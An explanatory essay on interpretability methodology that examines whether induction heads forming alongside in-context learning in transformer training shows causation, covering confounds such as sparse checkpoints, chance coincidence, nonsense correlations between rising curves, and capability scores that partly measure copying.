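# When a circuit and a capability appear together in training: confounds in inferring that one caused the other

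## What does co-timing look like, and what would causation mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Researchers often compare copies of one network from different points in its training. Sometimes they find that a circuit, a small set of the network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation, forms at about the time the network gains a new capability. A capability is something the network can do, as measured by a stated score on a stated task. Co-timing means that the circuit and the capability change in the same stretch of training. When people see co-timing, they are tempted to conclude that the circuit produced the capability.

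That conclusion may be right, but other arrangements produce the same coincidence. A confound is anything, apart from the circuit's own effect on the capability, that would produce co-timing or a misleading test result. Researchers have tested the inference most thoroughly, and in opposing ways, on a case in language models where the circuit is built around a component called the induction head and the capability is in-context learning. In-context learning is the improvement in prediction that comes from the text in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights.

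### Training and the parts of a transformer

A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a confident wrong prediction produces a much higher loss than a hesitant one. The unit of loss is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Lowering the loss by 0.4 nats means giving the right token about 1.5 times the probability.

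Training consists of many thousands of steps. In each step, the model predicts a batch of text, and an optimisation algorithm then shifts the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales this shift. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Researchers date a circuit or a capability by testing for it at successive checkpoints, so the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely they can date it.

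Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centers its description of them on the residual stream, a vector at each token position that starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers. A standard layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, a single matrix called the readout turns the final vector into scores for each possible next token.

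One part of an attention head's weights determines its attention pattern, which is how much it draws on each earlier position. A separate part determines what information the head takes from those positions and how it writes that information into the residual stream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and do not affect one another, but a head in a later layer can use what an earlier head has written, so heads in different layers can combine into a circuit.

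### The induction circuit

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text now reaches "Mrs" again. The induction circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next, completing the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B].

The circuit uses two heads. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the residual stream at "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Mrs", with the records at all earlier positions. It finds the match at "Dursley", attends to that position and copies its token, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. The rule holds for any [A] and [B], so the circuit also works on sequences that never occurred in the training data.

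A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this. How much a head attends to a position depends on the contents of that position and the current one. An induction head therefore has nothing to match unless a head in an earlier layer has already written information about what came before a position into that position. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

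Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used a prefix-matching score in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to find such heads in larger models. They drew 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and measured the share of a head's attention that went from each token to the one that followed its earlier occurrence. Because the tokens were random, repetition was the only clue to what came next. A perfect induction head would score close to 1. In eight small open models that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined, the scores ranged from 0.869 to 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

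The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, not what its output does. Olsson and colleagues therefore adopted a definition that also requires copying, which means the head's output must raise the score of the token it attends to. The two properties usually go together, but in their models above 16 layers a small number of heads matched prefixes well and had negative copying scores. A high prefix-matching score is also a poor guide to how much a model gains from its context. Across the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, the rank correlation between the highest induction score and the gain from context was 0.57, which is not significant with so few models (p = 0.139).

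### The observation of 2022

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training, with one training run per model. The models had between one and 40 layers, and the largest had 13 billion parameters. Some of the small models contained only attention heads, which makes their workings easier to trace.

The team measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. (The paper sometimes subtracts the other way round, which only changes the sign.) The difference is large when a model makes good use of a long context, because it then predicts the 500th token better than the 50th. Many people use "in-context learning" to mean a different quantity, few-shot accuracy, which is the accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with a few solved examples.

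The token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed level. For the large models, this window was perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. In the appendix on the small models, the transition comes somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. By the paper's estimate, over 75% of the final difference formed in the window. That implies a starting level below 0.1 nats, since a rise from 0.15 to 0.4 would account for only about 62%.

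Four things changed in the same window:

- The token-loss difference rose sharply.
- Induction heads formed, as the prefix-matching scores of particular heads showed.
- The training loss, which otherwise fell along a smooth curve, went through a small bump.
- The model's predictions began to change in a new direction. The team saw this by recording the loss on 10,000 fixed tokens at each checkpoint and projecting those losses onto two dimensions.

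Unlike the deeper models, one-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump in their loss curve, and never acquired much in-context learning.

The paper also examines which predictions changed in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the window, the model was better at finishing the repeated phrase "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would produce both effects. The passage is a single illustration, as the paper acknowledges, but it links the circuit to the behaviour by the type of change as well as its timing. It doesn't show how much of the 0.4 nats comes from this kind of copying.

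### The case for a causal link, and its authors' doubts

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that because the two changes coincided in many models, large and small, pure chance was very unlikely and some connection almost surely existed. The simplest connection, they reasoned, was that induction heads were the main mechanism behind the rise. On this view, one might "naively", in their word, credit the heads with the 75% that formed in the window.

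Most of the argument's risk lies in its last step, which relies on simplicity to choose among possible causal connections. Agreement among models does not show which connection is real, even if it rules out chance. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives three reasons for caution. First, the large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, so two changes appearing at the same checkpoint is weak evidence that they are connected. Second, something else might have enabled both changes. For example, heads could have learned during this window to use one another's outputs through the residual stream, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that need several heads. Third, the difference in loss between earlier and later tokens could stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. Prediction at the 50th token keeps improving, so the same gap may become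 harder to maintain, and new components may help maintain it. For this third reason, the paper presents the case for induction heads as stronger at the transition than at the end of training.

Co-timing was one of six lines of evidence in the paper. The others included a change to the architecture that let a single layer perform induction, tests of trained small models with heads removed, and examples from a large model of induction heads that also handled translation and abstract patterns. The paper graded the combined evidence by model size and graded the co-timing separately.

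| What the evidence should support | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |
| Either claim, from co-timing alone | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |

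The grades are lower for larger models, mainly because the team ran no removal tests on them. A full set would have needed a separate run for every head at every checkpoint. The case for large models therefore relies on co-timing and on their resemblance to small models. The team considered the resemblance close because every model with more than one layer went through the same transition. The alternative they considered most compelling was that large models have many more heads, and above some size other multi-head mechanisms that form in the same window could together account for more of the rise than induction heads do.

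### Three claims that "caused" can mean

The statement that a circuit caused a capability can stand for at least three different claims, and each needs its own experiment.

The operation claim is that the circuit carries out the capability in the model at one particular checkpoint. Researchers test this by ablating the circuit, which means removing or overwriting its output while keeping the weights fixed. If Y is the intact model's capability score and Y(ablated) is its score without the circuit, the claim requires Y − Y(ablated) to be large.

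The formation claim is that the circuit's appearance during training produced the rise in the capability. Testing it requires two training runs that share every step up to a checkpoint before the window, after which an intervention keeps the circuit from forming in one of them. If the claim is true, the rise should vanish or shrink in the blocked run. Suppose the token-loss difference goes from 0.15 to 0.40 nats in the ordinary run but reaches only 0.30 in the blocked run at the same step. The circuit's formation would then account for 0.10 of the 0.25 nats, or 40% of the rise. Making the circuit form earlier should also make the capability rise earlier. Both interventions must affect the capability only through the circuit. A penalty that blocks induction heads but also damages other heads would exaggerate the circuit's contribution.

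The indispensability claim, that the capability could not have developed without the circuit, is the most demanding. It requires the capability to stay absent from the blocked run however long training continues, and from any other run that lacks the circuit, even with different starting weights, data or architectures. One model that acquires the capability by another route is enough to refute it. If the blocked run in the example reached 0.40 nats after another ten billion tokens, the indispensability claim would be false, but the formation claim would still hold as a claim about when the rise came.

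In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between how a circuit operates and how it forms. They write that ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop. They recommend experiments that continue training from one checkpoint in several runs that differ in a single factor.

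How a capability operates in the finished model can also differ from how it formed, because models replace circuits during training. Barez and colleagues cite cases in which the components that carry out an algorithm change while the algorithm persists. The circuit responsible for a capability's original rise may therefore do little by the end of training, after another has taken over. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces a stretch of training in which a language model performs below chance. At the low point, copying a repeated name already harms performance, while the suppressing computation that matters in the mature model is still weak. Anyone who studied only the last checkpoint would find the suppression but miss most of the explanation for the dip.

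Causation does not require co-timing either. In grokking, best known from small networks trained on arithmetic, a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only after a long plateau. As Barez and colleagues recount, the circuit that lets the network generalise grows gradually during the plateau, and test accuracy jumps once that circuit outweighs the memorised answers. The circuit is a cause of the capability, but most of its growth comes before the jump.

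### Rival causal structures

The general problem is an old one in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* opens with two geysers, a mile apart, that erupt at irregular intervals but nearly always together. One suspects a shared source underground. Hans Reichenbach made the idea precise in 1956. If events A and B happen together more often than they would independently, so that Pr(A and B) > Pr(A) × Pr(B), and neither causes the other, then some earlier event C should account for it. Once C is known, the correlation should disappear:

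Pr(A and B | C) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C)

The same equality must hold where C did not occur. Philosophers have found many exceptions to the principle, but it suggests a check on training runs. If a shared schedule explains why a circuit and a capability appear together, then among runs with the same schedule, knowing when the circuit appeared should not help predict when the capability appeared.

The table distinguishes six possible causal structures for a circuit and a capability. Each arrow means "produces or sets the timing of", and the last column gives the expected result of blocking the circuit during training without disturbing anything else.

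| Structure | Diagram | Result of blocking the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | circuit → capability | The capability fails to rise, or rises later |
| Common cause | circuit ← earlier component → capability | The capability rises as usual |
| Outside timing | circuit ← schedule or data → capability | The capability rises as usual |
| Measurement artefact | circuit → score, with no arrow to the capability | The score changes, and better measures of the capability do not |
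| Chance | circuit, capability (no arrow) | The capability rises as usual |
| One cause among several | circuit → capability ← other components | Part of the rise remains |

Reichenbach's scheme also allows B to cause A, which here would mean that the capability caused the circuit. A capability is a fact about the model's outputs, so it cannot alter the weights by itself. But the components that produce it can change what the model has left to learn, and so help or hinder the circuit. Such a case counts as a common cause, because those components came before the circuit and affect both it and the capability.

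Outside timing differs from a common cause in that the shared influence is in the training setup rather than the network. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple equation in batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Models of different sizes that share those settings should therefore form induction heads at about the same point, so their similar timing is weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations would be.

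The circuit could still cause the capability even if the training settings affect when both appear. The settings might determine when the circuit forms, and the circuit might then produce the capability (a chain), or the settings might act on each separately (a fork). Changing the settings would shift both dates together in either case, so researchers have to hold the settings constant and intervene on the circuit to tell the two apart.

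Two trends can correlate by chance. Bread prices in Britain and water levels in Venice have both risen for centuries, so they correlate, although presumably neither affects the other and nothing drives both. Many measurements of a network also rise together early in training. Two abrupt changes in the same narrow window are better evidence of a connection than two slow trends, if the checkpoints are close enough together to show that the window is narrow. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained a new 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps, because the public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, were too sparse around the formation of induction heads for its analysis.

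Widely spaced measurements can also make separate possible causes look simultaneous. *When Do Attention Circuits Form* (2026) reports that in one Pythia model with about a billion parameters, induction heads and attention sinks (heads that put much of their attention on the opening token) appeared at the same point, about 6 billion tokens into training, but cautions that they may be two distinct transitions at finer resolution. If a capability also rose at that point, co-timing would not favour either kind of head as the cause. Barez and colleagues note that several kinds of attention head can specialise within the same window, so when an induction head forms along with a capability, other kinds of head are probably specialising too.

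The confounds to examine are these:

- chance, and checkpoints too far apart to date the changes closely
- scores that do not measure the capability they stand for
- a learning-rate schedule that sets the timing of both changes
- training data, or an order of the data, that sets the timing of both
- other components that form in the same window
- an earlier component on which both the circuit and the capability depend
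- backup circuits, which can do some of another circuit's work and so hide its importance when researchers remove it

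## How surprising is it that two changes fall in the same part of training?

Chance is the simplest alternative to a causal link between a circuit and a capability. Unrelated changes sometimes happen close together, and they seem to do so more often when researchers can date them only coarsely. A coincidence is more surprising when each change could have happened at any of many points in training that researchers can tell apart. The number of such points depends first of all on the checkpoints.

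### What a checkpoint can date

Checkpoints can only show that a change happened somewhere between two of them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore dates a capability to the midpoint between the last checkpoint without it and the first with it. That estimate can be wrong by up to half the gap between the checkpoints. When a circuit and a capability both appear in the same gap, either could have come first, by as much as the full length of the gap.

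Olsson and colleagues had about 15 checkpoints per large model, while the Pythia models each have 154: one at step 0, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart. Only one Pythia checkpoint, at step 2,000, would fall within Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

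Other public models are worse for this purpose. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several model families in *Learning to Read Out* before choosing which to study. Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000 of its main training phase. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, so a change at 3 billion tokens and another at 9 billion would look simultaneous. SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart.

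The range of the checkpoints matters as well as their spacing. He and colleagues decomposed the changing weights of Pythia-1B's readout into thousands of components, 24% of which were strong early and then faded. When they repeated the analysis using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%.

A jump between two adjacent checkpoints can also be less abrupt than it looks. In the Pythia runs of Baherwani and colleagues, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next, and the attention patterns the task needs appeared in the same gap. Because the gap was up to 1,000 steps long, we can't tell from the timing whether the attention patterns came first. The paper's causal argument relies on patching those patterns into the earlier checkpoint.

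### The chance calculation

Divide training into k intervals. Suppose that a circuit and a capability each appear abruptly in one of them, that every interval is equally likely, and that neither change affects the other. There are then k² equally likely pairs of dates. The two changes share an interval in k of those pairs, so the probability of a shared interval is k/k² = 1/k. They fall in neighbouring intervals in another 2(k − 1) pairs, so the probability that they land within one interval of each other is

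(k + 2(k − 1)) / k² = (3k − 2) / k².

For k = 15, the two probabilities are 7% and 19%. (Fifteen checkpoints give 14 intervals, or 15 if we count the one before the first checkpoint, but the choice hardly changes the result.) The larger figure applies if "at about the same time" counts as a match.

Both figures assume that the changes could have come at any point in training, which is rarely plausible. Loss falls fastest at the start, and many of a model's basic abilities appear then. If both changes had to happen early, the later intervals add nothing to the surprise:

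| Intervals in which either change could fall | Same interval | Within one interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% |

Two changes are more likely to share an interval if both tend to happen early, even if neither is certain to. If the circuit and the capability independently fall in interval i with probabilities p(i) and q(i), the chance that they share an interval is the sum of p(i) × q(i) over all intervals. For example, if each change has an 80% chance of falling in the first three of 15 intervals and a 20% chance of falling in the other twelve, spread evenly within each group, the chance of a shared interval is about 22%. That is about three times the chance if all 15 intervals were equally likely.

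The same correction applies to Pythia's 154 checkpoints. If two unrelated changes were equally likely to fall in any of the 153 intervals between checkpoints, they would share an interval 0.7% of the time. But if both must fall between steps 1,000 and 10,000, there are only nine possible intervals, and the chance of sharing one rises to 11%. The chance that they fall in the same or adjacent intervals is then 31%.

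These probabilities limit how strongly a coincidence in timing can support causation. Suppose a circuit that caused the capability would be certain to appear within one interval of it. Seeing the two appear that close together then multiplies the odds of causation against chance by 1/0.19, or about five, when all 15 intervals are possible, and by about two when only five are possible.

### Repeating the coincidence

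Olsson and colleagues relied on the number of models in which they saw the two changes together. If the changes coincide with probability p in one run and the runs are independent, they coincide in all m runs with probability p^m. At p = 0.19, that probability is 0.7% for three runs and 0.02% for five.

Independence here means that the times when the circuit and the capability appear in one run are unrelated to those times in other runs. This may not hold for runs that share a data order and batch settings. In the extreme case, the shared settings fix when the circuit appears and, separately, when the capability appears, so every run gives the same result. The probability that all m runs show a match is then p, the same as for a single run, however large m is. Many matching runs are therefore strong evidence against coincidences that arise separately in each run, but weaker evidence against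 a coincidence produced by the shared settings.

A better use of several runs is to check whether the dates vary together. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes this method for ecological experiments with many independent trials. The method compares the correlation between two species in the same trial with their correlation when each species is taken from a different trial. Applied to training, it tests whether a run's circuit date matches that run's own capability date better than it matches the capability dates of other runs. Anything that all the runs share affects both comparisons equally, so it can't explain a difference between them.

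With m runs, this test can pair circuit dates with capability dates in m! ways, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/m!, which is 17% for three runs and 4% for four. For the test to work, the dates must differ between runs by more than the checkpoint spacing. Baherwani and colleagues found such differences among Pythia models trained from different random starting weights. An earlier component that forms at a different time in each run and determines both dates could still explain a positive result.

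### Why rising curves correlate

Researchers often plot a circuit score and a capability score across checkpoints and report that the two curves are highly correlated. This correlation carries little information when both curves mostly rise. For example, the straight line t and the parabola t² have a correlation of 0.97 between 0 and 1. If two scores rise at every checkpoint, their rank correlation is exactly 1, whatever the shapes of their curves.

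The classic account of this problem is Yule's (1926) *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* Between 1866 and 1911, the proportion of English marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. Their correlation over those 46 years was 0.9512. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1/√46, or 0.147, for unrelated quantities, so the correlation was more than six standard errors from zero. But the formula assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. Both of Yule's series drifted slowly downwards, so each year's value was close to the last, and the 46 years provided far less information than 46 independent observations would have.

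Yule rejected the explanation that the progress of science had lowered both figures. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would have disappeared in a much longer record. To show how such flukes arise, he drew two sine curves, one a quarter of a period behind the other. Their correlation over a full period is zero. But over a short stretch each curve is nearly straight, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls, and values near zero are the rarest. The first few per cent of a training run is a short stretch of this kind, in which most scores are moving in one direction.

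Using more checkpoints does not solve the problem. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks with 10,000 points each, and the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. They also calculated that the standard deviation of the correlation approaches nearly 0.5 as the walks get longer.

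Rank correlations don't help either, although many people use them when they distrust the scale of a score. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that Spearman's coefficient keeps a standard deviation of about 0.47 however long the walks are, and Kendall's about 0.33. With 2,000 points, the 5% significance threshold in the standard tests is 0.044 for Spearman and 0.029 for Kendall. As the walks grow longer, the probability of a false positive approaches 1. Ordinary permutation tests fail in the same way, because shuffling the points of a curve destroys its smoothness and makes the shuffled correlations far too small.

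### Comparing changes instead of levels

Differencing replaces each score with its change since the previous checkpoint. Suppose there are 15 checkpoints, a circuit score jumps from 0 to 1 after the third, and a capability score jumps from 0 to 1 after the fifth. The original scores have a correlation of 0.71, even though the jumps are two intervals apart. The 14 changes in each score have a correlation of −0.08. If both jumps had fallen in the same interval, the correlation of the changes would have been 1. Ernst and colleagues point out that the steps of two independent random walks do not produce nonsense correlations, because the correlation between the steps tends to zero as the series grows.

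Differencing magnifies measurement noise, and it treats changes in neighboring checkpoint intervals as no closer together than changes far apart in training. Where checkpoints are unevenly spaced, as in Pythia, each change also has to be divided by the length of its interval, or long intervals will seem to contain the largest changes. If both scores change mostly at the start of training, their changes will still correlate for that reason alone.

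A circular-shift test checks whether the changes line up better than they would if one curve started at a different time. The analyst slides one series along the time axis, moves whatever falls off the end back to the beginning, and recomputes the correlation at each offset. This changes the alignment but keeps each curve's shape and smoothness. He and colleagues used a version of this test to check whether six measures of change in the readout peaked in the same stretch of training more than expected by chance. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, none of 200 randomly shifted versions matched the real alignment in the window from step 512 to about step 1,600 (p = 0.005). In Pythia-6.9B, p was 0.04. OLMo-2-7B also had a visible peak, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

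With few checkpoints, the test has little power. Fourteen intervals allow only 14 alignments, including the real one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/14, or about 7%. For two single jumps, the test is equivalent to the 1/k calculation and has the same weakness. It treats a jump as equally likely near the end of training and near the start. If both changes had to come early, comparison with the shifted curves makes the real alignment look more surprising than it is.

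Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, point out that wrapping a series round also causes a problem by making its first and last points neighbours. Their alternative trims r points from each end of one series and slides the other by up to r points in either direction, so that nothing wraps. Let B be the number of alignments, including the real one, with a correlation at least as high as the real one's. The test detects a relationship at the 5% level if B/(r + 1) is at most 0.05. Since B is at least 1, r must be at least 19, which requires more than 38 checkpoints. The 5% limit on false positives is guaranteed only if the series that slides is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Scores in early training are not stationary. Restricting the test to a stretch where both changes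 were possible reduces this problem, and comparing independent runs avoids it.

### Axes, thresholds and choices

Two changes can look close together or far apart depending on the plot's horizontal axis. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so steps 20,000 and 40,000 are as far apart as steps 1,000 and 2,000. In a plot from step 1 to step 143,000, each pair spans about 6% of the width. On a linear axis, the later pair spans 14% and the earlier pair 0.7%. Switching from a linear to a logarithmic axis therefore makes late changes look closer together and early ones further apart.

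The probability of a coincidence also depends on how training time is measured. He and colleagues tested when the rows of Pythia-160M's readout began to separate 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals. For 33 of the 35, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. They calculated that a category's largest gain would have a 10% chance of falling in that interval if it were equally likely to fall between any two adjacent checkpoints in their set. The chance would be 0.6% if every training step were equally likely, and about 17% if the gain were equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale of steps. We can't tell from the data which of these assumptions correctly describes chance. The 35 categories also aren't independent trials, because they all come from one matrix in one training run.

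The choice of threshold introduces a similar freedom. Suppose a circuit forms abruptly at step 5,000, while a capability score climbs steadily from zero at step 1,000 to its maximum at step 9,000. A threshold of 50% of the maximum dates the capability to step 5,000, the same step as the circuit. A threshold of 10% dates it to step 1,800, and one of 90% to step 8,200. Baherwani and colleagues count a capability as present once the correct token is the model's most likely prediction. This rule is reasonable, but it ignores any earlier rise in that token's probability. Reporting the start, midpoint and end of each rise would show whether the agreement depends on the threshold.

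Researchers can also find a coincidence by looking at enough curves. If five unrelated circuits each have a 7% chance of sharing an interval with the capability, the chance that at least one does is about 30%. Olsson and colleagues positioned the shaded window in their plots using only the slope of the in-context learning score. That is better than fitting a window to both curves, but the window is 2.5 billion tokens wide, so two changes inside it need not be simultaneous.

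### Inside the window: the Pythia-14M run

Saving checkpoints closer together can separate changes that seem simultaneous when checkpoints are further apart. The 14-million-parameter model in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* was saved every 100 steps, which gives 91 checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 10,000, compared with ten for the public Pythia models. Its training run used the same collection of text as the public model's, but in a different order and on different hardware, so changes may appear at different steps in the two runs.

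The study measured influence, which is how strongly a model's losses on two pieces of text rise and fall together when its weights are slightly perturbed. Each test sequence was a series of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and no two sequences shared tokens. If the model uses the same mechanism to predict the repeats in different sequences, a perturbation that worsens its predictions in one should worsen them in the others.

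Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then settled, while influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low throughout. According to the paper's text, the prefix-matching scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before influence between the repeated halves did, although the figure caption describes the two as rising together. The lag is evidently short even at this resolution.

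The order fits the idea that the heads first learn where to attend and that the model's predictions of repeated text then come to depend on them. But influence measures whether predictions depend on the same weights, not how good they are, so the token-loss difference could have begun to rise before, between or after these two events. The result also comes from one run of a very small model.

A second experiment in the same paper deliberately changed when the circuit formed. In a 3-million-parameter model, tokens that continued an earlier pattern counted four times as much towards the loss for 500 steps, at a different point in training in each run. All the runs had the same initial parameters and data order. Induction heads formed at about step 7,000 in the unmodified run and as early as step 5,000 when the extra weight came between steps 4,000 and 5,500. Applying the extra weight much earlier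 delayed the heads or kept stable ones from forming. The circuit can therefore form at a different time even when the data order is fixed. But the experiment can't show that a shift in the circuit causes a shift in the capability, because the extra weight directly trains the model to predict repeated text, by whatever mechanism.

### What order can establish

A circuit that forms after a capability has appeared cannot have started it. This is the firmest conclusion that timing allows, but it holds only if the circuit is detected as soon as it has any effect. A head that sends 10% of its attention to the right token may already improve predictions while falling below the threshold for an induction head. If the capability score is sensitive and the circuit score is strict, the capability can seem to appear first even when the circuit caused it. A circuit that does form later may still strengthen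 or take over a capability that something else started.

The opposite order, with the circuit first, is much weaker evidence. An earlier component could produce the circuit quickly and the capability more slowly by a separate route, so the circuit would come first every time without contributing to the capability. Even by chance, if each were equally likely to appear in any of 15 intervals, an unrelated circuit would appear in an earlier interval than the capability 47% of the time.

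The order of the two changes is more useful as evidence when combined with how close together they are. If researchers predict in advance that the circuit will appear in the same interval as the capability or in the one just before, unrelated changes will satisfy the prediction with probability (2k − 1)/k². For k = 15 intervals, this is 13%, compared with 19% when either order counts. If both changes can only occur in the first five intervals, it rises to 36%.

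## Does the capability score measure the capability?

Researchers never observe a capability directly, so they date it by when a score rises. With closely spaced checkpoints and enough independent runs, they can show that the circuit forms as the score rises more often than chance would explain, but the score may still not measure the capability. Part of it may measure the circuit's own output, in which case the score would rise as the circuit forms, whatever else the circuit does. The score also depends on the readout, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into predictions, and may rise when the readout starts to use information that earlier layers already encoded.

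### A score that includes the circuit's own work

The token-loss difference, L(50) − L(500), rises whenever something lowers the loss at the 500th token of a text more than the loss at the 50th. Copying does this because the 500th token has about ten times as many tokens before it as the 50th, so the pair of tokens it completes is more likely to have occurred already. Aoyama and colleagues found that repeated pairs become more common in natural text as the context gets longer.

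Let c(t) be the share of tokens at position t that copying helps to predict, and let s be the average number of nats it saves on each. When a model learns to copy, its loss at position t falls by s × c(t), so the token-loss difference rises by

s × (c(500) − c(50)).

Here is an invented example. Suppose copying helps on 10% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500, and saves 1 nat on each. The loss falls by 0.10 nats at position 50 and by 0.35 nats at position 500, so the score rises by 0.25 nats. That equals the rise from 0.15 to 0.40 nats that Olsson and colleagues observed, yet the model in the example has gained no other kind of in-context learning. (The example leaves out the tokens that copying makes harder to predict, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage.)

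Induction heads and a rise in the token-loss difference are then almost certain to appear together. Induction heads copy by definition, and text repeats itself more as it goes on, so the difference must go up when they form, unless something else offsets the gain. Olsson and colleagues make this argument themselves, comparing an induction head to a nearest-neighbour method, which improves with more examples. They conclude that such heads would contribute to in-context learning as they define it.

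That is a sound argument that induction heads raise this particular score, but it weakens co-timing as evidence for anything broader. The token-loss difference will rise when induction heads form whether they underlie in-context learning in general or only copy, so seeing the rise hardly changes the odds between the two hypotheses. The size of the rise is more informative, because the definition doesn't determine it. In text that seldom repeats itself, induction heads could form while barely changing the score.

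The score is also a poor stand-in for a general ability because it is a difference, so it can go up when the model gets worse. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the non-induction heads increased it. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or by copying from the context, so the context helps more when the general knowledge is damaged.

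After the transition, the score was also about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so the score, which compares only positions 50 and 500, doesn't reflect most of that advantage. Olsson and colleagues tried other pairs of positions and found little difference between models. Their result answers the objection that 50 and 500 are arbitrary, but not the one about copying, since repetition accumulates between other pairs of positions too.

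Measuring few-shot accuracy doesn't require comparing losses at different token positions. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that different heads drive few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference. But copying can also raise few-shot accuracy. If a prompt shows five film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the right label for the sixth is probably already in the prompt, so a model can often be right by repeating a label it has seen.

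Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They gave an ordinarily trained model with a billion parameters 34 tasks that are meant to require a new answer, each with five solved examples. Then they repeated the test with examples chosen so that none had the same answer as the question. Average accuracy fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. The fall was concentrated in tasks with few possible answers:

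| Task | Ordinary examples | Examples that never contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 2.7% |
| News category | 32.7% | 0.3% |
| Musician's instrument | 23.9% | 0.0% |
| Past tense of a verb | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Copying probably accounts for less of the sentiment score than the drop from 64.6% to 2.7% suggests. When a task has only two labels, leaving out the correct one means that all five examples have the wrong label. Such a prompt is misleading, and even a model that understood the task might follow it. The past-tense score did not change, because answers in that task rarely repeat, so copying an answer from the prompt could not explain a jump in past-tense accuracy when induction heads form.

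### A score that depends on the readout

A model's score for a candidate next token, called its logit, combines two things that both change during training. One is the final hidden state h, the vector that the layers have built up at the current position. The other is w, the candidate token's own row of numbers in the readout. The logit is their dot product, h · w. He and colleagues split the change in a logit between two checkpoints into three terms:

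Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The term Δh · w comes from the change in the hidden state, h · Δw comes from the change in the readout, and Δh · Δw arises because both have changed. For simplicity, suppose h and w are single numbers. If h goes from 1 to 3 and w from 1 to 2, the logit rises from 1 to 6. Of that rise of 5, 2 comes from the hidden state, 1 from the readout and 2 from the joint change. The logit would rise by the same amount if h went from 1 to 6 and w stayed at 1. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the logits alone, or from the probabilities, losses and accuracies they compute from them.

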